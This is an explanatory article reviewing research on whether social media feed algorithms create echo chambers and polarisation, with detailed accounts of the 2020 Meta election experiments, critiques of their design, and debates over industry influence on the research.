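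The search terms people use can push their opinions apart. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants in total. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote a search term for each. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic, and the lean tended weakly to match the person's beliefs. In another, the researchers randomly assigned people to search Google for either "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups' opinions then differed by 1.39 SD, a very large effect, though measured immediately after the search. For crime rates, the difference was 0.29 SD.

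Google needed no information about these people to give them one-sided results. But the algorithm still contributed, because it was designed to match their search terms closely. When Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that returned broader results, people updated their beliefs more. So even in search, the effects of user choice and the algorithm are hard to separate completely.

### YouTube

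YouTube's recommendations clearly influence what people watch. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of the site with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, which had about 2,500 participants each, people watched a first video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. Some people got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched, and others got three.

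The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. If everyone had chosen at random, the slant would have moved the share by about 12 points. With either set of recommendations, liberals and conservatives watched 4 to 5 points more from their own side than random choice would produce. In this setting, changing the algorithm affected viewing at least as much as people's preferences did, but it had few detectable effects on their opinions.

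The experiment shows what a slanted recommender can do, but the researchers deliberately made theirs more slanted than YouTube's. Other researchers have used bots that imitate viewers to find out what YouTube itself recommends, and their results conflict. Liu and colleagues describe a study with 100,000 automated accounts, which found that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme videos, although the videos grew only slightly more extreme along the chain of recommendations. Another study found that an account's extremist history stopped affecting YouTube's recommendations soon after the account began watching moderate videos. Liu and colleagues' own analysis of transcripts found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones, which is evidence against a typical rabbit hole.

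*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison that separates the effect of recommendations from that of users' own choices unusually well. Researchers gave bots the viewing histories of real people and let them follow YouTube's recommendations. The bots then saw less partisan material than the people did. Since both started from the same history, the difference presumably came from what the people searched for, subscribed to or reached through links on other sites.

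However, bots may miss some personalisation. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) points out that YouTube can draw on a user's visits to news websites that use Google's services, as well as their watch history. A bot that only watches videos makes no such visits. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), a study of YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign, cites work which found that recommendations influenced what users saw more than users' viewing influenced later recommendations. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so recent studies can't show whether the earlier algorithm led more people to extreme videos.

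### Why studies disagree

Whether researchers find an echo chamber depends heavily on what they measure. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 studies of social media published up to the end of 2023. Of these, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. The studies addressed different questions, so the 59% that found support does not mean there is a 59% chance that echo chambers exist.

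The studies that support the existence of echo chambers mostly looked for homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. A typical study collects likes, follows or retweets, maps who is connected to whom, and uses software to find clusters. This method tends to find echo chambers because people usually share what they agree with, and the most politically active users share the most. It misses posts that people read without reacting. Studies that measure the content people encounter, or survey people about all the media they use, find echo chambers less often. Most people also watch television, read news sites or talk to colleagues, and these sources add variety.

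Suppose Maya shares only the liberal columnist's posts, often sees her conservative cousin's, and watches the local television news. A study of sharing networks would place her in a liberal cluster, a record of her feed would show some conservative posts, and a survey of her media habits would show still more variety. These results are consistent, but only the first would count towards the 76.

Surveys have their own bias. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* explains that people overstate how much news they follow, because following news seems respectable, and that they struggle to remember where they found it online. Surveys can also ask about only a handful of outlets, so they may miss small partisan sites. Survey studies could therefore make people's media diets look more balanced than they are.

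Findings can differ even when the people studied are the same. Hartmann and colleagues cite research on Catalan members of parliament that found separate camps in one of their Twitter networks but not in their retweet network. Findings also differ by platform. Several studies found fewer signs of echo chambers on Reddit than on Facebook. Reddit users follow topics and have more control over what they see.

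Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the findings overall support the echo chamber hypothesis. That is reasonable if an echo chamber means a cluster of like-minded users. The findings are weaker evidence about feed algorithms, because the review uses "echo chamber" to cover filter bubbles as well, and users may have clustered through friendship or politics before any software ranked a post. Researchers' choice of methods also affected how many studies found echo chambers. Of the 129 studies, 85 used computational methods that tend to find clusters, often because Twitter once gave academics free access to its data. The reviewers add that journals may be less willing to publish negative results.

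### Low on average, high for a few

Budak and colleagues address a narrower worry, that feeds expose large numbers of people to false or extreme content. They argue that most people rarely see such content, and that most of the exposure is among a small group who usually seek it out. They say public debate obscures this because people cite large totals without comparing them to everything else users see. For example, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their feeds.

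Their review gives similar figures for other sites. Around the same election, untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites, and the fifth of people with the most conservative reading habits made 62% of those visits. 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposures to extremist channels. Many of these viewers subscribed to the channels or arrived from other sites, and only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations pointed to extremist channels.

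These figures show that the typical user doesn't see large amounts of extremist content, but they don't show that the harm is small. Suppose 1,000 people see an average of one extreme post a week. If each person sees one, probably little happens. If ten people see 100 each and the rest see none, the average is the same, but those ten might come to believe what they read, and one of them might act on it. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, so even 1% of them would be 2.3 million people.

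Budak and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and want platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers and be held accountable for it. They also warn that most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Exposure may be higher in countries with fewer reliable news outlets, or where platforms employ few moderators who speak the local language.

Their argument does not settle the filter bubble question, because a feed can be one-sided without containing anything false or extreme. A liberal who sees only accurate stories about Republican scandals would count as having no exposure to misinformation, as would a conservative who sees only accurate stories about Democratic ones.

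## What did the 2020 Meta election experiments find?

Around the 2020 US election, academics and Meta ran experiments to test whether what people see on social media changes what they think, which a record of what they see cannot show. They altered the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users, and paid other users to stay off the platforms for six weeks. Some of the feed changes greatly altered what people saw, but none of the six experiments found a statistically significant effect on polarisation, meaning one that, by the standard the researchers had set, chance would rarely produce.

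The experiments mainly test the claim that feeds change people's attitudes, which is one step in the argument for regulating feeds. The experiment that gave people a chronological feed is also relevant to the proposed remedy.

### How the project worked

Meta's researchers started the project with Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who brought in 15 more academics. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics proposed and selected the research questions and study designs. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not block a finding. The lead academic authors had the final say over the text. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics. However, the project's rapporteur argued that Meta's influence on the agenda had reduced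 the academics' independence.

Meta kept the raw data. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta collected the data together with NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. Meta's staff wrote the code that processed the platform's records, the academics reviewed and approved it, and both teams did the analysis. The academics saw only totals for the data on all US users. An archive at the University of Michigan now holds data from the experiments, with names and other identifying details removed, and outside researchers can apply to use it to check the results.

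Meta recruited participants by placing survey invitations at the top of people's feeds from 31 August to 12 September 2020. Iyer reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation and that 193,880 of them, or 1.3%, consented. They agreed to answer surveys, share records of their activity and have their feeds altered, but the researchers did not tell them which alteration to expect. They could withdraw at any time. The researchers also planned to end a change early if it affected participants' welfare much more than expected, a stopping rule borrowed from clinical trials.

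People who accept such an invitation are not typical users. In the experiment on like-minded sources, for example, about half the participants had a college degree, 54% leaned Democratic, and they used Facebook more than the average user. The researchers therefore gave more weight to under-represented groups. The weighted results are better estimates for all users, but they are less precise because they depend heavily on a few participants. The unweighted results, which describe only the volunteers, sometimes differ from the weighted ones, especially on political knowledge.

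The researchers also registered their analysis plans before they had the data. This guards against trying many analyses and reporting whichever gives a striking answer. The plan for the deactivation experiment, filed on 22 September 2020, listed the main outcomes, the subgroups to compare and the equation to use, and included empty versions of the main tables. The changes to feeds began two days later, and most lasted until 23 December. The researchers surveyed participants before and after the election.

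### A chronological feed

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the ranked feed. Of the six experiments, this comes closest to testing the alternative feeds that Thune's bill and the Digital Services Act would offer, though neither requires chronological order. The researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce affective and issue polarisation, and that people would learn less about politics and take part in it less.

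The first effect was that people used the platforms less. Participants with the ranked Facebook feed spent 73% more time on the site each day than the average monthly user in the United States, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. That is a drop of about 21% (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). Dean Eckles, who worked for Facebook until 2017, had published a prediction of only an 8% drop before the results came out. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023), he suggests that the decline reinforced itself, because people who log in less also post less, so they get fewer likes and have less reason to come back.

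The chronological feed also changed what people saw. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% on Facebook, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%, and by 22.1% on Instagram, presumably because sorting by time removed much of the ranking's protection against problematic material. Political posts became more common on both platforms. Uncivil posts fell by 43% on Facebook but did not fall on Instagram. A law that required a chronological feed to solve some other problem could therefore expose people to more posts from untrustworthy sources.

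Neither kind of polarisation changed significantly. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, puts the effect on affective polarisation below 0.03 standard deviations in each of the project's three experiments on feed ranking. Those three are the chronological feed experiment and the next two described here.

The result for political knowledge depends on whether the results are weighted. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in their weighted results. Eckles reports that, among the volunteers, the chronological feed reduced knowledge of recent news by 0.035 SD (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.061). So the volunteers probably learned slightly less, but it is unclear whether Facebook users in general would.

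In Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, Neil Malhotra, one of the study's lead authors, gives two possible reasons why such a different feed had so little effect on attitudes. Political attitudes change slowly, and people who find a feed dull may turn to cable television or other websites, which can also be polarising. Some participants did go elsewhere. Iyer reports that time on TikTok rose by 36% and time on YouTube by 20%.

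### A feed without reshares

Posts go viral through reshares, which are posts that people pass on from other accounts. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed reshares from some participants' Facebook feeds for three months. They expected that seeing less inflammatory material would make these participants less polarised.

The share of political news in the feed fell by more than half, and posts from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. People clicked and reacted less and followed fewer links to partisan news sites, but they spent only about 5% less time on Facebook. Posts from groups and pages replaced many of the posts that friends had reshared.

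Guess and colleagues also found that the volunteers clearly learned less about the news, but were unsure how far this would apply to all users. Reshares include rumours but even more reporting from trustworthy outlets, so removing them all reduced both.

Affective polarisation did not fall. Eckles gives an unweighted confidence interval of −0.005 to +0.030 SD, which excludes all but a tiny reduction among the volunteers and leaves open a small increase. This is fairly strong evidence against the prediction that removing viral posts for three months would make people noticeably warmer towards the other party. Eckles had predicted a fall of 0.02 SD, which is outside the interval.

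### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

The chronological feed and the removal of reshares affected political balance only indirectly. Nyhan and colleagues changed it deliberately in a study of 23,377 Facebook users, half of them in a comparison group. For the other half, Facebook used its estimates of who leaned left or right to rank everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower for three months, whether or not it was political. If Maya's feed had been altered, Facebook would have pushed down both the liberal columnist's posts and her liberal friend's pictures of a new kitchen.

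Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these participants saw, against 53.7% in the comparison group. On a typical day, they saw 92 like-minded posts instead of 143. The share from sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share from sources with no clear leaning rose more. Participants also saw slightly fewer uncivil posts and fewer posts from accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation.

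People whose feeds were changed spent about as much time on Facebook as before. When they did see a like-minded post, they were more likely than the comparison group to click on it, react to it or comment on it, and they were less likely to respond to a post from the other side.

The researchers had chosen eight main outcomes in advance, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims about the election. None changed significantly. An additional, unplanned test ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction on all eight. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth outcome, how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, rose by 0.056 SD. Critics of echo chambers would expect it to fall, but the estimate was imprecise and the rise could be due to chance.

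Nyhan and colleagues also checked whether some groups reacted more strongly, such as people with extreme views or those whose feeds had been especially one-sided. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant effect in any of their 272 planned subgroup estimates. They reduced like-minded posts rather than adding more because they did not want to risk polarising people. The results therefore cannot show what adding like-minded posts would do, and that effect need not be equal and opposite to the effect of reducing them.

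### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) made the largest change, by paying people to deactivate their accounts. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for money. Just over a quarter, chosen at random, received $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Both groups were paid to take a break, so they differed mainly in how long they stayed away.

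Not everyone kept to the agreement. Before the experiment, about 90% of participants used their platform on a given day. After the first week, usage was about 15% in the six-week group and almost back to normal in the other group. The larger payment therefore reduced use by roughly 83% (0.75 ÷ 0.90). To estimate the effect of staying off completely, the researchers essentially divided the difference between the groups by this reduction. For example, a difference of 0.025 SD would give an estimated effect of 0.030 SD. The method assumes that the larger payment influenced people's politics only by keeping them off the platform.

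People who left Facebook spent some of the time they saved on other social apps, and about one extra minute a day on news apps. Their political activity fell by 0.167 SD (compared with 0.090 SD for people who left Instagram), mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. They were about as likely to vote as before, and the confidence intervals rule out a change in turnout of more than about 1.6 percentage points.

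Leaving Facebook reduced participants' knowledge of recent news by 0.098 SD. They were less likely to know, for instance, that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. But they may have become better at recognising false stories, by 0.042 SD, although this improvement was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They were also less likely to believe that the election involved millions of fraudulent ballots. Facebook seems to have spread both news and falsehoods, as the experiment on reshares also suggests.

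People who left Facebook or Instagram also felt slightly better. A separate paper on the same experiment, listed in *US 2020 Election Study* by New York University's CSMaP, estimates that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041.

### A possible effect on votes

The deactivation experiment's most surprising estimate was for the presidential vote. The researchers scored a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026 (confidence interval −0.046 to −0.005), an effect that could decide a close election. The average would fall by the same amount if 13 in every 1,000 people switched from Trump to Biden, since each switch lowers a person's score by two.

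On its own, the estimate is statistically significant, with a P-value of 0.015. If Facebook had no effect on votes, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero only 1.5% of the time. But the researchers tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by luck. This is called the problem of multiple comparisons. If neither platform affected any of the outcomes and the 16 tests were independent, the chance of at least one P-value below 0.05 would be 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

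The researchers had therefore committed in advance to judging results by a Q-value, which takes the other tests into account. If they accepted every result with a Q-value below 0.05, they would expect no more than about 5% of the accepted results to be false alarms. The vote estimate's Q-value of 0.076 narrowly misses the threshold, so Allcott and colleagues wrote that Facebook access may have affected votes, but they did not count this as a significant finding.

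Other evidence from the experiment is mixed. About 20% of the comparison group reported a different vote from the one they had planned, so some people could still change their minds. Yet leaving Facebook hardly changed opinions of Trump. Given how closely opinions and votes usually go together, that change would be expected to lower the vote score by about 0.008, less than a third of the estimate. The effect might be real, but it needs another experiment to confirm it. It also applies only to people willing to leave Facebook for $150.

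### What one null result excludes

The same experiment had a null result for affective polarisation. The estimated effect of leaving Facebook was a reduction of 0.031 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.062 to just below zero. The measure combined people's ratings of each party's supporters, its candidates and its members' intelligence.

The interval excludes any fall greater than 0.062 SD. If the measure were a thermometer gap with an SD of 25 degrees, as in the earlier example, leaving Facebook might narrow an average gap of 50 degrees to 48.5, but not to 45. The interval also excludes an increase, so the result offers little support for the idea that people who left became more hostile because they lost touch with the other side.

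The result is consistent with a fall in affective polarisation of anywhere from almost nothing to 0.062 SD. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. A fall of 0.031 SD would reverse about a year and a half of that growth, and a fall of 0.062 SD about three years. That would be a substantial effect for a few weeks away from one website. It would be wrong to report this result as proof that Facebook does not polarise people.

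The result also doesn't prove that Facebook does. The interval barely excludes zero and the P-value is 0.049, but the Q-value, which accounts for the other tests, is 0.189, far above the researchers' threshold. No effect at all is therefore still a reasonable reading. The Instagram estimate was almost the same, a fall of 0.030 SD, and its interval, from −0.064 to +0.003, includes zero even without that correction.

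The result for issue polarisation was clearer, because the confidence intervals for both platforms exclude changes of more than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. All of these limits apply only to people who stayed off the platform for five weeks longer than the comparison group.

### No political adverts

Campaigns can target adverts at chosen groups of voters, which has raised a separate worry about manipulation. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the election, they replaced all political adverts with other adverts for some users. For another group on Facebook, they removed only the adverts that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters. The researchers had planned to continue until December,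 but Meta stopped running political adverts after the vote.

Removing the adverts had no significant effect on any of the nine main outcomes. According to the 2025 working paper, the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge, participation and belief that the election was legitimate.

The adverts help explain this, because campaigns mainly used them to raise money from people who already agreed with them. The average Facebook user in the comparison group saw 23 political adverts a week, but Democrats and Republicans mostly saw adverts for their own party. Among presidential adverts, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade.

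Removing only the targeted adverts appeared to raise the Trump vote score by 0.027, with a P-value of 0.0069. That looks stronger than the evidence from the deactivation experiment, but the Q-value was 0.158 after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also had good reason to suspect chance, because removing all political adverts, including the targeted ones, had no such effect.

Even with results this precise, the adverts may still have been worth the money. The results rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes for every $1,000 that a party spent on adverts to its own supporters. But the researchers cite an estimate of about six votes per $1,000 for television adverts, and a campaign might value an effect of that size even though it would be too small for this experiment to detect.

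### Fewer untrustworthy sources

In the most recent of the six papers, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (July 2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from pages, groups, accounts and websites that repeatedly published misinformation. According to an outside researcher's commentary, UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a source counted as untrustworthy once Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice. Sources that the fact-checkers missed counted as trustworthy.

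Such posts made up 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. As in the studies of extreme content, a minority saw most of them, with about 23% of Facebook users receiving nearly 80% of the posts. For the most exposed 2.5%, untrustworthy sources supplied around 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups.

The experiment involved nearly 16,000 users, half of whom had these sources removed from their feeds for three months. Exposure fell by about 70% on both platforms. The researchers measured ten outcomes on each, including polarisation, trust in the media and the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and found no measurable effect on any of them.

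For most participants the change was small. UTS puts it at about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, which would be unlikely to alter anyone's view of the other party. The result for the heaviest consumers, whose feeds changed much more, is more informative, and their views did not change measurably either. But the estimates for this group are less precise, and it is the group that gives most reason to worry. The comparison group's feeds were also not entirely normal, because Meta had introduced emergency measures against false content around the election. The experiment would be hard to repeat in the United States, where Meta ended its fact-checking programme in April 2025.

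### The six experiments compared

The table shows how large a change each experiment made and what it found for affective polarisation. The figure for reshares is unweighted, and the other ranges come from slightly different tests, so a narrower range does not necessarily mean a better experiment.

| Experiment | Platform and length | Main change | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram, three months | Time on Facebook down 21%, untrustworthy posts up 69% | Not significant, effect below 0.03 SD |
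| No reshares | Facebook, three months | Political news down by more than half | −0.005 to +0.030 SD |
| Fewer like-minded sources | Facebook, three months | Like-minded share 36.2% instead of 53.7% | Effects of 0.12 SD or more excluded |
| Deactivation | Facebook and Instagram, six weeks | Use down by about 83% | Facebook −0.062 to just below 0 SD, Instagram −0.064 to +0.003 SD |
| No political adverts | Facebook and Instagram, six weeks | Political adverts removed | Effects above 0.043 SD excluded |
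| Fewer untrustworthy sources | Facebook and Instagram, three months | Exposure down by about 70% | No measurable effect |

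## How much do findings of no effect rule out?

Meta treated the null results as good news. When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarisation or have meaningful effects on political attitudes. The academics were more cautious, saying in a joint statement reported by Euronews (2023) that they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that the changes might not have lasted long enough, the platforms might have been around too long for a different feed to matter, or people might have got their information elsewhere.

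Critics go further, arguing that Facebook altered its feed during the experiments, that experiments on individuals cannot measure effects on a society, and that Meta had too much influence over the research.

### Emergency changes to the feed

Facebook made 63 temporary changes to its feed around the election to limit false claims about voter fraud. Researchers call these "break-glass" measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the measures overlapped with the chronological feed experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The experiment compared the chronological feed with Facebook's ranked feed, so the company had changed one side of the comparison partway through. The paper on the experiment did not report this.

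Bagchi and colleagues estimated how much it mattered using a separate Meta dataset on views of links to more than a thousand news sources. The share of views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day, and the drop lasted until early March. They concluded that the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds. If so, Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation less than the experiment suggested.

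In the experiment, untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6% of the ranked feed and 4.4% of the chronological one. If the emergency measures cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout, it would have been roughly 3.4% without them (2.6 ÷ 0.76). The chronological feed would then still have contained more untrustworthy material than the ranked one, but about 29% more rather than 69% more.

Even this may overstate the problem, because the drop covers only the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches and add that a surge of election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

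*Is big tech harming society?* (Graham, 2024) reports that Guess and colleagues, responding in *Science*, accepted that their results might have been different if Facebook had changed its algorithm in another way, but maintained that the findings still held. Meta told the journal that it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time. However, *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a critique of such collaborations, says that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the changes. If both statements are right, readers lacked important information that the researchers had.

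The project's own later work supports part of the criticism. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, counted posts that US users had reshared at least 100 times. Between July and December 2020, the number of these posts fell by about 30%, but the number rated false by fact-checkers fell by about 90%. The researchers think content moderation probably caused part of this. They also write that the feed's ranking rules did not change significantly "as far as we can tell", but the academics asked Meta for more details of the emergency measures and did not get them. Misinformation was also falling well before the most intensive measures began in October, so other changes that Facebook has not documented may have contributed.

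Facebook was therefore unusually free of misinformation during the experiments, which weakens any conclusion about how its ranking normally treats untrustworthy sources. This is less of a problem for the null results on polarisation, because removing most of the remaining untrustworthy posts from some users' feeds did not measurably change their attitudes. The emergency measures removed fewer such posts, so that removal probably doesn't explain the null results, although the measures may have changed the feed in other ways too.

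### What experiments on individuals miss

A more fundamental objection would apply even if Facebook had not changed its feed. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that experiments on individual users cannot reliably measure effects on a society, because people influence one another.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical power grid. Its engineers have noticed that blackouts happen when demand is high, but don't know whether demand causes them. They pick a few substations at random and suddenly raise the demand there. The rest of the grid compensates and the lights stay on, so the engineers conclude that surges are harmless. They repeat the test on many more substations, and the whole grid fails, including the substations where they changed nothing. They again see no difference between the two groups of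 substations, so they conclude that demand has nothing to do with blackouts. Both conclusions are wrong because the engineers compared individual substations, while the failure happens across the whole grid.

In the experiment on like-minded sources, Facebook altered the feeds of about 11,700 people, or roughly one in 20,000 of its monthly US users. If Maya had been one of them, nearly everyone she knew would still have had the ordinary feed and kept sharing what it showed them. If ranking had made the whole country angrier, Maya and the comparison group would both have lived in that angrier country, so comparing them would not reveal the change.

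Effects may also build up slowly. If a ranked feed widened the gap in feelings between the parties by 0.005 SD every three months, the change would be far too small for any of the Meta experiments to detect. If those changes added up, they would come to 0.2 SD after ten years, which is about as much as affective polarisation has grown in a typical decade since 1978, according to the estimate Allcott and colleagues cite. But they might not add up, because the effects of political messages often fade, and a user who has already absorbed years of partisan posts may learn little from another month of them.

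Finally, removing a cause doesn't always undo its effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of Duolingo, a language-learning app. Long-time users who stop for a week will speak the language about as well as before, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. The effect measured over a short break can even be the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks tend to become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial might make smoking look healthy.

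Nyhan and colleagues thought their estimates for individuals offered some insight into society. That is reasonable if feeds work mainly by persuading each reader separately, since large effects of that kind should leave some trace when the feed changes. It is much less reasonable if feeds work by changing politicians, publishers or the tone of public life. The objection shows that the null results are compatible with serious harm to society, but it isn't evidence of that harm. It would apply equally to any null result from an experiment on individuals.

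The objection also raises a problem for the laws. Thune's bill would let individual users switch to another feed while their friends kept the ranked one, which is close to what the chronological feed experiment tested. The experiment's design is therefore a strength for predicting how the switch would affect the people who use it. If years of ranked feeds have polarised people in a way that removing the feed cannot reverse, the switch will not reverse it either. The switch might still protect new users, whom the Meta experiments did not study separately. A later experiment on X tested for such lasting effects by switching the ranked feed on for some users and off for others.

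### Meta's part in the research

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's official observer. He watched about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews with members of the two teams. He discussed his conclusions in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview for Tech Policy Press. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but thought the academics had only "independence by permission". He did not think other projects should copy the arrangement.

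Some academics wanted to invent and test new features that might reduce polarisation, but Meta would not allow it. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom and was told it could not have them. After the journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that providing such data would have been possible. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew.

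Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they told Wagner that these were the papers least likely to find large effects. The first headlines were reassuring. There is an innocent explanation for the order, which the academics agreed to: experiments are easier to analyse, and prestigious journals like them. Wagner did not think the evidence settled the matter. He also attributed some of the project's weaknesses to haste, because the teams had only a few months to prepare. He told Times Higher Education that future projects should avoid "building the plane while we are flying it".

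None of this suggests that anyone tampered with a result. The academics had registered their plans in advance and controlled the final text, but a company can still favour experiments that are unlikely to find much. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this design bias in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, and they count the choice of statistical standards as part of it. They note that Meta accepted P-values below 0.1 in its own research on the benefits of Facebook for well-being, whereas the election project's researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Under the looser standard, the possible effect of leaving Facebook on the presidential vote would have counted as a finding.

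The inconsistency is real, but it counts more against the well-being research than against the election project, which needed the correction because it measured many outcomes.

Meta's public account of the project deserves more criticism than the papers do. Wagner said that Clegg had gone beyond their findings, and that no serious researcher thought social media was the only cause of polarisation. So when Clegg used the word "alone", he was denying a claim that hardly anyone makes. The academics' summary, published by CSMaP, says that changes lasting three months did not notably affect political attitudes. Clegg's statement leaves out the three months. He conceded that the questions "are not fully settled", but he also said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence", which is hard to reconcile with Wagner's account.

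The argument about independence has continued, with one group of critics accusing recent studies of giving companies control over how variables were coded. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, strongly rejected this but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. The critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that relying on a platform's own categories makes findings hard to replicate. "Control" seems too strong, because the academics reviewed and approved Meta's code. But the academics had to trust some of Meta's work, since they could not use the raw data to rebuild measures such as Facebook's estimate of each user's political leaning.

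Such ties are common in the field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. For 49% of the papers, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20% of the papers themselves showed any sign of a link to industry. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the researchers thought the journals' rules required authors to disclose.

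Meta's employees appear among the Meta election project's authors, and disclosures published by NBER, an American economic research organisation, list some of the academics' other links to technology companies, so the project is not an example of that secrecy. More relevant here, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with industry ties were especially common in research on why users share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms' structure affects what spreads. They did not test whether ties made the findings more favourable to companies, and they could not tell whether funding changed researchers' interests or companies supported people whose interests already suited them. In either case, the published research may cover users' behaviour more thoroughly than platforms' design.

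### Evidence from whole populations

Researchers can compare societies, regions or generations if experiments on individuals cannot settle what feeds do to a society. The largest review of such work, by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, covered nearly 500 papers on digital media and politics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who include Lorenz-Spreen, report that many of the papers linked social media use to greater political participation and knowledge, and that at least as many linked it to growing polarisation and the success of populist parties. Most of these links are correlations, so they could arise because people with strong political views spend more time online.

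Some studies in the review come closer to showing cause and effect by comparing places that got internet access at different times. Suppose one of two similar towns got fast broadband earlier because it was nearer to an existing cable. If hate crime then rises there first, broadband is a plausible cause. Studies of this kind have fairly consistently found that internet access or social media use increases hate crime, support for populists or polarisation, or reduces trust.

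This is the best evidence that the society step might be true, but it has several weaknesses. Companies usually connect richer or denser places first, and those places may differ politically for other reasons. The method also assumes that the cable affected politics only through the thing being studied. That is doubtful for social media, because broadband also brings news sites, online shopping and streaming, and may take readers away from the local newspaper. The results apply only to people whose internet use depended on the cable, and the method stops working once everyone is connected. The most important weakness for laws about feeds is that broadband brings the whole internet, so even a perfect study of this kind could not show that ranking posts, rather than being able to read and write them, had caused the harm.

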